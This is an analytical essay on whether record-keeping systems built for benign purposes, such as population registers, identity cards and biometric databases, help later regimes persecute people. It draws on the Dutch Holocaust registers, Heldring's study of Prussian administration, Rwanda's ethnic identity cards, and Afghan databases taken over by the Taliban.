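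The blog essay *Panoptopia and the Pushbutton Panopticon* uses the same image of a switch as Snowden. The image suits legal rules, since a government can repeal a privacy regulation in a day. Practice usually changes more slowly, because somebody has to write the new searches and train officers to act on the results.

An administrator could wipe a database in an afternoon if there were no backups, but people depend on the data. Wiping a pension register would stop the pensions, so officials will hesitate until they are certain of the danger, and by then the new government may control the building. Records that the service no longer needs, such as the metro's old journey records, are easier to destroy in advance.

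Even in a democracy, voters may not want to dismantle the system. In Volokh's fuller model, once the cameras have been bought, the people who objected to their price no longer have a reason to remove them. Only 40% of the public would prefer no cameras to the maximum version, so a proposal to take them down would fail, even though 58% would have voted against building that version before any cameras were bought.

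The claim about speed is therefore sound for systems that provide a service people need every month, and weaker for optional ones.

### Advantages other than cost

Besides money and staff, an abuser of a benign-origin system gains records on nearly everyone, including people nobody suspects yet. Broad coverage matters even more when an abuser links two sets of records. If each set covers 98% of the population and their gaps are unrelated, about 96% of people appear in both. If each covers half the population, only a quarter do.

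The details are also more likely to be true, because people who want a pension have to give the right address. But people are honest only as far as it suits them, so a tax return may have a false income and a correct address. The address would still be enough for an officer who wants to find the person at home. People will also become less honest once they learn about a hostile new use, so the records collected before then are the most valuable to an abuser.

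Opting out is hard because it means giving up the service. A person can avoid the Moscow fare gates by paying another way, but there may be no other way to draw a state pension. The phone network is even harder to avoid, since a phone can't receive calls without revealing its location to the carrier. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The New National ID Systems* argues that a widely used identity system encourages other organisations to collect identity data by making it easier and cheaper. Anyone who opts out then has to avoid those organisations too.

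Finally, a new use of an existing system is harder to see than a new system. Journalists and neighbours will notice if a government puts up thousands of cameras in the street. If the cameras are already there, the government can load a different watch list without anyone outside the control room seeing a change. The public knew nothing of the NSA's watch list while it ran. The political theorist William Galston said of the agency's later programmes, in Lawfare's *William Galston on the NSA Controversies*, that they had checks and balances on paper, but members of Congress who knew the facts could not discuss them publicly. New uses can still be exposed, because they involve contracts, logs and staff who may talk, as Snowden did.

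These advantages are a better argument than cost for considering benign systems more dangerous than repressive ones. A successor could also inherit cheap equipment from a secret police force, but that force's files would cover fewer people, and those people would have had good reason to hide things. A repressive government can get near-complete coverage by compulsion, as the authorities in colonial Kenya did with the men who had to carry the *kipande*, but it then needs officers to enforce registration, while a welfare office largely does not.

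### Whether surveillance brings tyranny about

Amitai Etzioni, an American sociologist who argued that his country gave privacy too much weight against public safety, thought people with such fears misunderstood where tyranny comes from. "Cards do not transform democratic societies into totalitarian ones," he wrote of national identity cards. The columnist Alan Ehrenhalt quoted the line in a 1999 article and added that whips are a tool of torture but not a cause of it. The University of Vermont's *Affirmative-Consumer/Internet-Other Affirmatives*, a collection of evidence for debaters, reproduces the article.

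After the attacks of September 2001, Etzioni went further in *Terrorists in Balance* (2002), arguing that totalitarian governments arise when a country ignores a major new threat and a frightened public turns to strong leaders, not when the country modestly adjusts its policies in response. If he is right, cameras that scan crowds for known terrorists, which he was willing to consider, might make tyranny less likely.

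The objection works against some versions of the worry. The Brennan Center's *A Dictatorship of Data Banks* (2013) recalls that the privacy expert Arthur Miller told the Senate in 1974 that "a dictatorship of data banks" could be as repressive as one with tanks and machine guns. That makes it sound as if records alone could oppress people. Etzioni is right that somebody has to take power and decide to persecute people, usually for political reasons.

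But the five-step argument doesn't assume that records cause tyranny. Its claim is that a tyrant who comes to power for unrelated reasons will do more harm, or do it sooner, with a register than without one. Ehrenhalt's comparison with whips hides this, because a torturer can make a whip in an hour, while a government may need years to compile a population register. A stronger reply would be that a determined regime would build its own system anyway, since that addresses how much the lack of a register would hinder a tyrant.

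Etzioni's second claim is harder to dismiss, since a system that made tyranny less likely could do more good than harm even if a tyrant might inherit it. In the earlier illustration, a government that needs two years to build a system does 800 units of harm if it starts from nothing and 1,000 if it inherits one. People would therefore be better off with the system only if it cut the chance of such a government by more than a fifth, from 26% to below 21%. If the government could build its own in three months, a cut of one-fortieth would be enough. If it could never build one, the system would have to prevent tyranny altogether.

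Etzioni offers no cases to show that modest surveillance has any such effect. The political scientist James Morone gave a reason to doubt it in *Too Much Privacy?* (2001), a review of Etzioni's book *The Limits of Privacy*. He described how Goshen, a small town in New Hampshire, reacted after the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado. Two children had spray-painted a threat on the local school, and although the police caught them right away, officials began searching every pupil's bag. Only one of Morone's neighbours was troubled by the searches. School violence nationwide had by then fallen by more than 30% in five years. Morone concluded that people can panic while a danger is shrinking, and that politicians often encourage them.

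If Morone is right, new measures against a threat may not calm the public as Etzioni expected, and could leave more tools for whoever gains from the next panic. Morone thought Etzioni's tests for limiting privacy were sensible, but quoted James Madison's warning that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He worried about who would be targeted, since fear of crime in America had fallen hardest on black men.

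Etzioni came to accept part of the argument. In *A Cyber Age Privacy Doctrine* (2014), he wrote that the greatest threats to privacy now come from later uses of personal information, not from its collection. He wanted the law to control what governments do with data they have obtained lawfully. That is a concern about repurposing, though he framed it as a threat to privacy and did not predict a dictatorship.

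### Tax records and roads

Another objection is that if this argument is a reason not to build cameras, it also seems to be a reason not to have tax offices or roads. Tax offices have records of where people live and work, and roads let the police reach them. A later government could use both to persecute people without paying to build them.

As early as 1837, an American court objected that slippery slope reasoning would "break down every useful institution of man". Volokh, who quotes the line, accepts that slippery slope arguments can't always win. Creating a police department may lead to arming it, then to officers willing to shoot innocent people, and eventually to a police state. All of this has happened somewhere. Societies create police departments anyway, because they often need to take the risk.

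Roads make it easier to reach people, but they don't reveal who anyone is or where a particular person lives, so the argument's first step doesn't apply to them. That step starts to apply when someone installs cameras that read number plates. A government could keep the road and its benefits without installing the cameras, or it could install them and delete their records after a few days.

The argument covers tax records, and people have applied it to them. In 1942 Congress was considering whether employers should withhold income tax from wages. Martin Popper of the National Lawyers Guild, an association of left-wing lawyers, warned in a brief that Volokh cites that taxes which are easy to collect tend to grow. Congress adopted withholding anyway. Popper was worried about higher taxes on the poor, but withholding also requires employers to tell the government who works for them, which would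 help anyone trying to find a person during the day.

It is sensible to keep tax records despite their danger, because a country needs taxes to pay for courts and hospitals. The argument would imply abolishing these records only if every danger were a sufficient reason to abolish something. For a tax office, the argument matters mainly for deciding which details to record. German tax offices, for example, record whether an employee belongs to a church that levies church tax, because the state collects that tax for the churches. If the churches collected it themselves, the state could tax incomes just as well without keeping a list of members.

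## Records and administration in the Holocaust

Before the Second World War, Dutch municipalities commonly recorded their residents' religion, much as German tax offices now record membership of some churches. Between 73% and 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. Many historians attribute part of that difference to Dutch record-keeping, and the Dutch population register is now one of the most cited examples of a benign system that a persecutor took over. The register helped the Germans, but it lacked the information they most wanted, and later statistical work suggests that competent administrators may have mattered more than any one list.

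### The register before the invasion

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under national rules since 1850. Clerks first wrote addresses in bound volumes and later used loose cards for each family. In 1938 they began keeping a separate card for each person. Tammes (2009) explains in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* that the cards stayed up to date because residents had to report a move or a marriage.

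H. W. Methorst, a statistician who had once run the national office of population registration, wrote in 1938 that the new registration system would follow each person "from cradle to grave". *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) quotes him as expecting simpler municipal administration and better social research. The system was complete before Germany invaded in May 1940. Its origin was benign, since few of the people it covered had reason to object to either purpose.

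Jacob Lentz succeeded Methorst as head of population registration and ran the State Inspectorate, the office that supervised the municipal registers. He also designed an identity card that was hard to forge. Dutch citizens aged 15 or over had to carry it from the summer of 1941, and from January 1942 the cards of Jews had a large black "J".

### What the register could not show

By July 1940 the German administration wanted a list naming every Jew in the country. Its first plan was to have mayors copy the names from the existing registers into a separate index, which would not have required Jews to cooperate or even know about it. The argument about ready-made capacity predicts that a successor will use existing records in this way.

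Lentz advised against the plan. The cards showed only whether someone belonged to one of the two Jewish congregations, while the Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, and tracing everyone's grandparents through older records would take years. Lentz also expected the German Security Police, who were to hold the index, to muddle it because they had no experience of such work. The Germans dropped the idea, but this protected nobody, because Lentz then wrote the instructions for the scheme that replaced it.

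In January 1941 a decree required everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with the mayor within a month, or longer in Amsterdam. People filled in a form with 20 questions, and officials compared the answers with the population register. Hardly anyone refused. Many assumed the authorities could easily find the same facts in government or congregation records, and that their neighbours knew anyway. The population register therefore probably helped the Germans even where it had no information, because people believed hiding the truth was pointless.

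The missing information affected fewer people than Lentz's advice might suggest. Tammes (2017), *Surviving the Holocaust*, studied a list of some 77,000 Amsterdam residents whom the Nazis classed as "full Jews", usually because they had three or four Jewish grandparents. About 92% of them belonged to a Jewish congregation. If the population register matched what people wrote on their forms, the Germans could have found more than nine in ten of them without a new registration. They needed one because they insisted on a racial definition, whereas a persecutor who accepted a religious definition could have started straight away with the existing register.

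The municipalities worked quickly. By 24 March, three-quarters of those with Jewish residents had sent in their forms, and by early May all but twelve of the country's 1,050 municipalities had reported. The inspectorate rented a punched-card machine to count the results. It sent back the forms from 324 municipalities with a list of corrections, most often because the mayor's initials were missing, and the mayors promptly made them. The final count, for 1 October 1941, was 140,001 "full Jews".

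The occupier had a checked national list about nine months after the decree. It is impossible to say how long the list would have taken without the register, since officials checked each form against it. The wait made little difference to the outcome, because mass deportations did not begin until July 1942.

### From cards to arrests

Clerks marked the population card of each registered Jew with a "J" and put a clip on top to make it easy to find in the drawer. The inspectorate also used the forms to make two copies of a separate card index, one of which went to the Central Office for Jewish Emigration, the German agency that chose whom to deport. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, writes that making the index took several months, even with 25 typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans gave orders to the Jewish population.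 The Security Police did not wait. In January 1941 they began demanding lists directly from municipalities, one province at a time.

By 1942 many of the addresses on the forms were out of date, but the municipal registers had the new ones. The Germans asked the municipalities for new lists with each person's exact address. Most lists were due by 15 July 1942, the day the first deportation train left Westerbork, a transit camp in the north-east. Most victims either received a summons at the listed address or were at home there when police came for them. The constant updating of addresses was probably the hardest part of the pre-war system for the Germans to replace, because a one-off registration doesn't keep track of people when they move.

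The records also let officials catch people who claimed an exemption. In 1941, 18,886 "full Jews" had said they were married to non-Jews, which would later have spared many of them from deportation. The inspectorate thought this number was too high, and in September 1942 the Germans made these couples register again. By the end of November, only about 9,500 people had succeeded. Some of the others had misunderstood the original question, and the new rules excluded some real marriages, such as those of Jewish men without children. Even so, Tammes thinks thousands more people might have qualified for exemption if nobody had counted them.

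Seltzer and Anderson distinguish microdata, records that identify individuals, from mesodata, statistics for areas small enough to guide operations on the ground. The Germans had both in Amsterdam, where officials used the registration to map the districts where Jews lived. Tammes argues that the map was so deadly because the city's police also had the addresses, and used them to take thousands of people from their homes in the evenings. Mesodata alone can be enough to target a group whose members live close together, as the US government's use of the census against Japanese Americans in 1942 showed.

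The Dutch inspectorate adapted the same system to register Roma and Sinti, whose fate Seltzer and Anderson describe as, if anything, worse.

### Belgium, France and Denmark

About 104,000 of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands died. At the Belgian death rate, the number would have been about 56,000. Belgium and France also registered their Jews, so the existence of a Dutch register does not by itself explain the difference.

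| Country | Jewish population | Share who died | Registration of Jews | Who governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 73–75% | Everywhere, in 1941 | German civilians, mostly from the SS and the Nazi Party |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 40% | Everywhere, from the winter of 1940–41 | German army |
| France | 320,000 | 25% | 1940–41, less accurate outside Paris | German army in the occupied zone, with a French government at Vichy |
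| Denmark | 8,000 | Under 10% | None | Danish government until August 1943 |

Belgian municipalities kept a separate index of Jews, which anyone could consult. Antwerp hired forty extra staff and updated its cards every day, and Brussels hired twenty. All the municipalities took part, so the existence of a list cannot by itself explain why the Dutch death rate was so much higher than Belgium's. Within Belgium, 65% of Antwerp's Jews died but only 37% of those in Brussels. Antwerp's records were better in some respects and its police were more willing to help with arrests, so comparing the two cities cannot separate the effects of these differences.

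In France the effect of police cooperation is easier to see. No French census had asked about religion since 1872, so in 1940 nobody knew how many Jews lived in the country. The authorities then made Jews register, and the Paris police kept their file up to date. In July 1942 French police used names and addresses from official files to arrest almost 13,000 people in the Paris region. Church leaders protested, the United States put pressure on the Vichy government, and in early September Vichy leaders suspended large-scale arrests. The files were still as good as they had been in July, but French police had stopped using them for mass arrests. *General Introduction Part II*, a teaching text from the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure (EHRI), notes that the Germans then could not use any of the thirty trains they had set aside for October.

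Denmark did not register Jews, so when the Germans decided to deport them in 1943, they tried to steal a list. On 31 August, three men took papers from the law office of the Jewish community's chairman, and on 17 September German soldiers raided the community's own offices. They found little, because the board had moved its records to public archives nine days earlier. The plan for the arrests then leaked, a rabbi warned the congregation, and resistance groups took about 7,200 people by boat to Sweden.

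The missing list may have helped Danish Jews, but they also had a warning and a neutral country within reach. The arrests in Rome that October suggest that the records might not have helped the Germans much even if they had found them. The SS officer in charge in Rome had a stolen membership list of the Jewish community, another list from the Interior Ministry and a map of the city. But rumours of the operation had circulated for days, and many people had already left or gone into hiding, so their addresses were of little use to the police.

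The Germans could also make a list if they lacked one. In Athens, the Italian occupiers destroyed their lists of Jews before they withdrew in 1943, and the rabbi and community leaders refused to supply another. The Germans ordered Jews to register at the synagogue. In March 1944 they deported Jews from the city.

### Why so many Dutch Jews died

Historians disagree widely about how much records contributed to the Dutch death rate. *La persécution des Juifs en Belgique et aux Pays-Bas* (Griffioen and Zeller, 1998) reviews half a century of explanations. Léon Poliakov emphasised the influence of the SS, and Raul Hilberg the lack of escape routes and forests. Helen Fein thought the Belgian administration had cooperated less with the Germans than the Dutch one had. J. C. H. Blom, who was the first to compare the Dutch figure systematically, gave most weight to an efficient bureaucracy, with its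 nearly complete population register and hard-to-forge identity cards.

The occupation regimes also differed. Germany had about 34 policemen for every 1,000 Jews in the Netherlands, 27 in Belgium and 23 in France, but these ratios differed much less than the death rates did. Who commanded the police may have mattered more. In the Netherlands an SS general, Hanns Rauter, controlled the German police and had reorganised the Dutch police so that they answered to him as well. In Belgium most of the German police were soldiers under an army administration that wanted to avoid unrest. The army administration got the deportation of the roughly 4,000 Jews with Belgian citizenship postponed.

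Hiding was also less common and less successful in the Netherlands than in Belgium. In both countries, about half of those who received a written summons ignored it. But Croes estimates that at least 28,000 Jews in the Netherlands, roughly a fifth of the total, went into hiding, and that their pursuers caught at least 12,000 of them. In Belgium about 30,000 hid, nearly half the total, and the Germans caught at most 8,240.

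The identity card probably contributed to this, since people in hiding needed false papers. So did a group of 54 Dutch Nazis in Amsterdam that existed only for persecution. Its members received a bounty for each Jew they seized, and they caught about 8,370. The Dutch case is therefore mixed. A benign register supplied addresses for the summonses and the evening arrests, while bounty hunters and an SS-led police force pursued people who had left those addresses.

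### Different fates on the same list

In the Netherlands, Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registration. If they are right, this would be strong evidence that registration made Jews more likely to be killed, because both groups lived in the same country under the same occupiers.

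Tammes's 2017 study gives reason to doubt that explanation. Everyone in it was on the Amsterdam registration list, yet among otherwise similar people, the estimated chance of survival was 34% for those born abroad and 24% for those born in the Netherlands. Some refugees may have escaped registration and so be missing from the study, but that cannot explain the difference among people who were on the list.

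Many of the immigrants had fled Nazi Germany and may have understood sooner what the Germans intended. German Jews also held posts in the Jewish Council and in the administration at Westerbork, which let them postpone their own deportation and that of their relatives. In Antwerp and Paris, however, Jewish immigrants were more likely than native-born Jews to be deported.

Other differences within the Amsterdam list were even larger. Among otherwise similar people, the estimated chance of survival was 13% for an unskilled worker, 37% for a senior manager or professional, and 63% for someone married to a non-Jew. The same clerks had recorded all of them in the same way, but their chances depended on whether they had money, friends outside the Jewish community or a legal exemption.

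### Testing registration across Europe

Tammes's 2009 study tested two claims. The stronger is that the Nazis could not have murdered Jews on a large scale without registering them first. The weaker is that registration helped the Nazis kill Jews, so death rates should be higher where it took place.

Tammes divided 21 countries and areas occupied by or allied with Germany into three groups. In the first, the authorities registered Jews before deporting or killing them. In the second, they registered only some Jews, or began registering them after the killing had started. In the third, they did not register Jews. If registration helped the killers, death rates should be highest in the first group and lowest in the third.

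Death rates instead rose by an average of 10.6 percentage points with each step towards less registration. The p-value was 0.196, so if registration had no connection with death rates, chance alone would produce a slope at least this steep about one time in five. Death rates within the first group ranged from 18% in Bulgaria to 92% in Kavala, a Greek town under Bulgarian rule. Apart from Denmark, the places without registration had death rates of 90% or more.

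The Germans did not need a register to murder Jews on a large scale. In the Baltic states, Ukraine and Belarus, German killing squads and local helpers shot most of the more than two million victims in or near the places where they lived. The killers seldom had a register, but Jews often lived close together, and local police or neighbours pointed them out. In Riga the murders began in July 1941, and registration began only in September. In Vilnius the Germans demanded a list from the Jewish Council and never got it, so they estimated the number of people in the ghetto from ration cards. A survivor from Kavala, in Greece, recalled that registration there had been unnecessary because everyone knew who was Jewish.

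The weaker claim is more plausible than Tammes allows. The places without registration differed from the rest in ways that would have raised the death rate anyway. Antisemitism was generally stronger there, Jews were easier to find, and the Germans used open terror against the population instead of working through local officials. The Germans often skipped registration because they could kill without it. The test therefore compares places that differed in how the killing was done as well as in whether Jews were registered. A fairer comparison would cover only north-western Europe, but Denmark was the only country there without registration, and it was unusual in other ways.

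A test with 21 cases can also miss a large effect. By the usual calculation, a slope of 10.6 with that p-value is compatible with a death rate anywhere from about 27 points higher to 6 points lower for each step towards less registration. If it was 6 points lower, full registration would have raised the death rate by 12 points compared with none, which in the Netherlands is almost 17,000 people.

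Tammes considers a comparison within the Netherlands the better evidence. All Dutch municipalities kept the same kind of register and cooperated in registering Jews, but survival rates varied widely among the 122 with at least 25 Jewish residents. According to figures from Croes, who did the underlying research with Tammes, about 12% of the 430 Jews on the list in Winschoten survived, compared with 52% of the 1,264 in Enschede and 67% of the 229 in Zeist. Officials in the province of Zeeland started drawing up lists of Jews in June 1940, before anyone ordered them to, but Zeeland had the highest survival rate of any province.

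Croes correctly concludes from this variation that registration did not doom people. Tammes goes further and treats it as evidence that registration was not even useful, but the variation cannot show that. Every municipality kept a register, so registration cannot explain the differences between them, but it may have raised the death rate in all of them. Measuring that effect would require municipalities without a register.

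Tammes concedes earlier in the article that the high Dutch death rate seems partly due to registration, because the marked cards made it quick to trace people and most victims were summoned or arrested at their recorded address.

The local differences offer some evidence of how lists led to deaths. Croes and Tammes found that fewer Jews survived where a larger share of the local police was pro-German, but whether the mayor was pro-German made no significant difference. One possible reason is that supplying names and addresses was routine work that mayors of all political views got done, while the police had more freedom in how hard they searched.

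### Old Prussian borders and the deportations from Germany

A study of Germany itself points the other way. In *The Cost of State-Building*, the economist Heldring (2025) studies state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, whatever they are, and asks whether places with more capable local governments deported more of their Jewish residents.

The study compares towns near Prussia's old border, on either side of it. Prussia gave its towns wide powers to run their own affairs in 1808 and kept extending them. Other German states did less. In Bavaria, for example, an edict of the same year barred municipalities from hiring staff without approval. After Prussia united Germany in 1871, towns on both sides of the border belonged to one country. If local governments on the Prussian side were still stronger in the 1940s, the comparison should show what difference that strength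 made.

Heldring uses deportation records from the German Federal Archives to compare 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of the old border. The two sides had been alike in many ways that might otherwise explain the result, including the number of Jewish residents, medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote. The study's headline figure is that formerly Prussian municipalities deported 36% more people, after adjusting for how many Jews lived in each place in 1939. The main estimate is 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, which is 45% when converted exactly. For an average municipality, the difference is between about 126 people deported on the Prussian side and 88 on the other.

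The border could mark some other difference, such as better railways. Heldring therefore collected data on more than 400 deportation trains, many of which stopped on both sides. Comparing stops made by the same train removes any effect of its size, route or guards. The trains took on 74% more people at stops in former Prussia, relative to the number of Jews still living there. Much of that difference comes from Berlin, where many of the trains started. Without Berlin, the difference is close to the one found near the border.

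Prussia might also have conquered places that were already more antisemitic. To check this, Heldring looked separately at land Prussia had gained by chance, usually because a ruler had died without a male heir, and found a similar result.

### What capable officials did

The Gestapo, the secret police, ran the deportations, but municipal officials did much of the preparation. In Leipzig in January 1942, the mayor met the heads of the local police, the finance office and the labour office to plan for a deportation train. The city provided a school gymnasium, and later the labour office, as an assembly point, and ran trams to take people there. When the Gestapo brought a list of names from the Jewish council, municipal officials added people who were missing and crossed off those they believed dead. A town with accurate records and well-organised transport could do this work more thoroughly.

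The same formerly Prussian towns were better at ordinary government. Both before and after the Nazis took power in 1933, they supported more of their unemployed, collected more tax per person and performed better on services such as roads and rubbish collection. Their staff were more specialised, and they were less likely to send out-of-date figures to the national statistical yearbook, a small sign of better record-keeping.

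Before 1933, antisemitic violence was no more common in Prussian towns than in towns across the old border. Heldring reached this finding by counting 744 incidents from the last years of democracy, such as beatings and attacks on shops. Most were committed by Nazi party thugs, who did not need the help of municipal officials. The border began to matter when persecution became government policy and officials had to organise it.

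This makes hatred an unlikely explanation for the border effect, though antisemitism still mattered. The effect was larger in places that had seen pogroms in the Middle Ages, where Heldring thinks residents were readier to collaborate. It was also concentrated in municipalities with these features:

- The Nazi vote in 1933 was above the median.
- The regional Nazi leader had been unusually active in deporting people before it became national policy.
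- The municipal staff had a steeper hierarchy, with more white-collar employees for each manual worker.
- More of the white-collar staff were tenured civil servants, a status that partly rewarded commitment to the job.

Heldring takes the first of these as evidence that democratic oversight can limit the abuse of a capable state, but that infers a lot from a vote share. The Nazis abolished local and national elections after taking power, so by 1941 no voter could remove a mayor for helping with deportations. A low Nazi vote may instead show that residents were less willing to denounce people or that officials were less willing to help. The finding is consistent with local opinion restraining officials, but it doesn't test whether elections prevent abuse.

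It is also hard to tell which part of Prussian government caused the harm, because governments that were better at collecting rubbish were also better at tracking residents, and Heldring does not separate the two. Formerly Prussian towns spent more on their police under the Nazis, so some of the difference may come from policing, which was already closer to repression than welfare work is.

### When the administration is what gets repurposed

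The two studies can both be right because they compare different things. Tammes compares places with and without a registration of Jews, and finds no sign that registration raised the death rate. Heldring compares stronger and weaker local governments in one country, all under the same national laws and covered by the same 1939 census, which asked about Jewish grandparents, and finds more deportations where administration was better. A list may therefore matter less than having officials who can make one, correct it and organise transport for the people on it.

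The Dutch events fit this explanation. The old register did not contain the list the Germans wanted, but they got one because a national office could design a form and more than a thousand municipalities would carry out its instructions. A German official wrote in May 1941 that the municipalities and the inspectorate had been loyal and had taken great trouble. The organisation that Methorst had praised for simplifying administration was at least as useful to the occupiers as the cards it kept. If the cards had burned in 1940 but the staff had stayed at work, the Germans would probably still have had a list before the deportations began, though a less reliable one.

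This weakens the case against any single benign database, because a capable government can replace it. But it supports the broader worry that institutions built for benign ends can be used for repression. Municipal government exists to provide services that nearly everyone wants, and in Germany it gave the Nazis a ready-made capacity that their own thugs lacked. Much of that capacity, such as the Leipzig trams, had nothing to do with watching people.

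Heldring's figures also allow a rare estimate of how much harm stronger administration added. An average municipality on the non-Prussian side deported 88 people, about 70% of the 126 deported by one on the Prussian side. On that estimate, the stronger administration accounts for 38 of the 126 deportations, and the regime would have carried out the other 88 with a weaker one. The comparison can't show what would have happened in a place with hardly any administration, since even the German towns with weaker administrations had mayors, clerks and a police force.

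Heldring does not recommend making local government worse, but suggests that anyone who strengthens a state should also study what would keep a later government from abusing it. A school of thought going back to the sociologist Max Weber holds that a professional civil service is itself such a protection, because impartial officials will delay or refuse illegal orders. Some officials did resist, such as the head of Frankfurt's finance department, who got Jews taken off transports and hid a Jewish woman at home. In general, though, the more professional administrations deported more people. The Nazis had taken care to make each measure legal before carrying it out, so Heldring leaves open whether the same officials would have obeyed orders that broke German law.

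## Systems inherited, captured or broken into

When the Germans took over the Dutch population register, the clerks who ran it kept working, an advantage few later successors have had. A company that maintained one of Afghanistan's state databases refused to keep working after the Taliban took power, and Myanmar's army seized the capital's new cameras only seven weeks after they went live. Intruders have used wiretapping functions in Greek and American phone networks without the owners' knowledge. In most of these cases, there is better evidence that people had reason to be afraid than of what the successor gained.

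### Rwanda's ethnic register

Belgium, which governed Rwanda until 1962, began issuing identity booklets there around 1930 to tighten its control over taxes and justice. It had earlier considered making Africans wear metal bracelets linked to a huge fingerprint register. Officials wrote Hutu, Tutsi or Twa in each booklet, on a line labelled "tribe" until 1944 and "race" from then on. *Le papier conjure-t-il la menace* (Piton 2019) treats this entry as one detail in a general system of identification. Seltzer and Anderson give it more weight, because registration helped to fix identities that had been fairly loose, mainly so that the Belgians could favour Tutsi.

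In 1956 and again in 1958, a council of Rwandan notables asked to have the ethnic label removed, but it stayed. The king, Mutara Rudahigwa, argued that the label depended on whatever people chose to declare, and that some newspapers were using it to divide the country. Some Belgian officials wanted to keep it for their statistics, and the leaders of a growing Hutu movement wanted to keep it because, they said, nobody could measure the Tutsi hold on public posts without it.

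After independence, Rwanda's Hutu-led governments used ethnic classification to enforce quotas on Tutsi. Under a 1981 law, everyone over 16 had to carry an identity card with their ethnicity below the photograph. Each commune, the unit of local government, kept a matching file on each person's family, work and changes of address. Anyone who stayed in another commune for more than three days needed a permit. Seltzer and Anderson add that communes sent the capital monthly population figures and lists of people who had moved, all classified by ethnicity.

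Some mayors strictly enforced the ethnic label on identity cards. Jovithe Ryaka, a Tutsi, told a Paris court in 2018 that a clerk who played football with him had made him a card marked Hutu. The mayor fined the clerk 500 francs and issued a new card marked Tutsi.

It is hard to call this register benign. Like the men who had to carry the *kipande* in Kenya, Rwandans had no say in the Belgian system. After independence, many of the Hutu majority may have approved of limits on Tutsi. If a system counted as benign whenever most people could accept it, a majority's control of a minority could then pass as benign. The records of births and addresses were ordinary administration, but the ethnic label had become a tool for controlling a targeted group. The state didn't need the label to run the rest of the system, and the government that took power after the genocide issued cards without it.

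President Juvénal Habyarimana had announced the same change in November 1990, a month after war began with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. Extremist newspapers campaigned against it, claiming that Tutsi were already passing as Hutu with forged papers. By April 1994 the government had not handed out any of the new cards.

### Cards, lists and neighbours in 1994

The genocide killed between 800,000 and a million people in about three months. Soldiers, militiamen and residents checked identity cards at roadblocks, which were often only a few hundred metres apart. At Gikondo, in Kigali, gendarmes with a list of names gathered people in a church and compared their cards with the list. Militiamen then killed them with machetes and clubs. A United Nations officer who reached the church that afternoon later gave a tribunal this account, based on what witnesses had said.

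A false identity card could save a Tutsi's life. One Tutsi woman had obtained a card marked Hutu in 1979. Killers took her to the edge of a pit four times, and each time they let her go after seeing the card. A hotel worker in Butare survived by altering the ethnic label on his card, but he said this worked only because nobody in the town knew him. In his home commune, people would have recognised him as a Tutsi.

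Piton retells a story from the political scientist Timothy Longman about Claudette, a young woman who had grown up as a Hutu and had a genuine Hutu identity card. When rumours began about her family, neighbours sent a delegation to her father's home region, where people remembered her grandfather as a Tutsi. Killers murdered her father and grandfather, but she survived in a convent.

The killers distrusted the cards too. Officials warned on the radio that the RPF had stolen blank ones, and people at roadblocks killed or threatened some Hutu whose faces they thought looked Tutsi. Near Kigali, some communes had written "RP" on valid cards, for *registre de la population*. Guards mistook the letters for a mark of the RPF and killed some of the people carrying those cards.

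In June 1994 the prefect of Kigali, Tharcisse Renzaho, told radio listeners that removing the ethnic label from identity cards was pointless. He said officials could look people up in the population registers, and where the war had destroyed the registers, neighbours knew each other well enough. The Butare and Claudette cases suggest he was largely right about people who had stayed at home. The cards mattered more in towns and on the roads, where killers met strangers.

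Local officials also did much of the organising, as they had in German towns. In 1999 the Rwandan government listed the people it suspected of leading the genocide, including 78 of the 139 mayors in office when the genocide began. Besides contributing the registers, they handed out weapons, held meetings and lent official vehicles. Seltzer and Anderson wrote in 2001 that killers had used the register to plan, but that nobody had yet worked out its role in detail. In 2019 Piton still thought the history of the identity cards was largely unwritten.

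### The databases left in Afghanistan

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they gained control of a state that foreign donors had helped to computerise. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, from March 2022, examines six systems. The organisation interviewed 12 Afghans who knew the systems well, including six judges, and also UN staff, researchers and American officers.

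| System | What it was for | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity card | Issuing electronic identity cards | A general claim by a Taliban commander |
| US military biometric database | Identifying security threats and Afghans working for the US | Captured handheld scanners; one detailed account of a scan |
| Afghan biometric database | Keeping criminals and Taliban members out of the army and police | Unknown |
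| Army and police payroll | Managing and paying staff | Conflicting accounts |
| Intelligence agency payroll | Managing and paying staff | A former official said the Taliban had seized equipment |
| Supreme Court payroll | Paying judges | Judges' suspicions, based on raids and an arrest |

The identity card and the judges' payroll come closest to systems built for benign ends, but both held far more data than they needed to identify people or pay judges. The identity database recorded religion, ethnicity and tribal links, and the judges' payroll held their iris scans, home addresses and number plates. The police payroll also named two people who had vouched for each recruit, with their addresses and families.

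The American military database is much further from benign. It had records of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, including detainees, people who might pose a security risk, and Afghans who worked on American projects or applied for jobs on American bases. Soldiers used handheld scanners that could each store several thousand profiles, with details such as which American agency a person worked for. So a captured scanner could be useful even without a connection to the main database.

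In the best account of the Taliban using a scanner, they used one of these devices on a former military commander, whom they detained for 12 days in November 2021. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises, and he recognised the device from his American training. "They told me they took my fingerprints to check if I was military," he said. He said they also told him they would kill him if he was. They found no match and released him. The Taliban clearly wanted to use the technology, but it failed to identify him.

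The evidence from judges is more worrying but less direct. On the night the Taliban took one city, they searched a judge's home and then her mother's home. The judge believed that her mother's address was only in the court's system. In Bamiyan, Taliban officials arrested a judge who was trying to renew his passport. Colleagues in an online group said his fingerprints had helped identify him. Both accounts fit a search of the payroll database, but an informer or a court employee could also have supplied the information.

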